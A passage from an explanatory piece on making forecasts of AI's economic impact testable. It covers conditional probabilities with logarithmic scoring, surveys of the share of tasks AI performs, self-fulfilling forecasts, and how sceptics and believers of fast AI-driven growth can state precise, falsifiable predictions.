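The economist calculated the growth probabilities from a model, then moved both slightly towards 50 percent because the model could be wrong. The model assumes that growth is normally distributed around an underlying rate, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Growth then exceeds 3.5 percent about 90 percent of the time if the underlying rate is 5.4 percent, and 23 percent of the time if it is 2.4 percent.

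Because the condition has a probability of its own, so does each of the four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches 10% of tasks, growth above 3.5% | 25.5% | −1.4 |
| AI reaches 10% of tasks, growth 3.5% or less | 4.5% | −3.1 |
| AI falls short, growth above 3.5% | 17.5% | −1.7 |
| AI falls short, growth 3.5% or less | 52.5% | −0.6 |

The economist gets a score in every case. The score is worst if AI spreads as widely as the condition requires but growth stays ordinary.

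The survey has to measure how much work AI does, not just how many firms use it. Researchers could ask a random sample of workers what they did in the past hour and which parts AI did or helped with, then weight the answers by pay.

Forecasts can also influence what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the industry. A forecast of fast growth could likewise persuade executives to build data centres, which would help make the forecast come true. Adding a forecast for total factor productivity (TFP), or excluding investment in data centres from the growth figure, would reduce this problem.

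Sceptics can make their claims just as precise. Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks" could become a forecast that growth in 2029 will stay below 8 percent even if AI performs 30 percent of tasks by January 2030. Believers in the extreme scenario would have to reject this, because 8 percent is about five typical yearly fluctuations below the 15.4 percent they expect. If AI did not reach 30 percent of tasks, the result would not be evidence about bottlenecks, so the sceptic should also give the probability that AI will reach that level.

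Long-run forecasts need the most work before they can be tested. ProMarket reports that Verschuere and Cameron's framework predicts about $2 trillion in long-run output gains and the loss of about 20 million American jobs. The amounts are specific, but "long-run" could mean 2035 or 2060. Forecasters who cannot name a year can give probabilities for several, such as a 10 percent chance that the gains arrive by 2030, 40 percent by 2035 and 70 percent by 2045.

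Someone who expects 20 percent growth by 2035 can say now what share of tasks AI should perform in January 2028 and how a lower share would change the date. For example, they could predict at least 7 percent of tasks and commit to moving the date to 2038 or later if the survey finds less than 4 percent.
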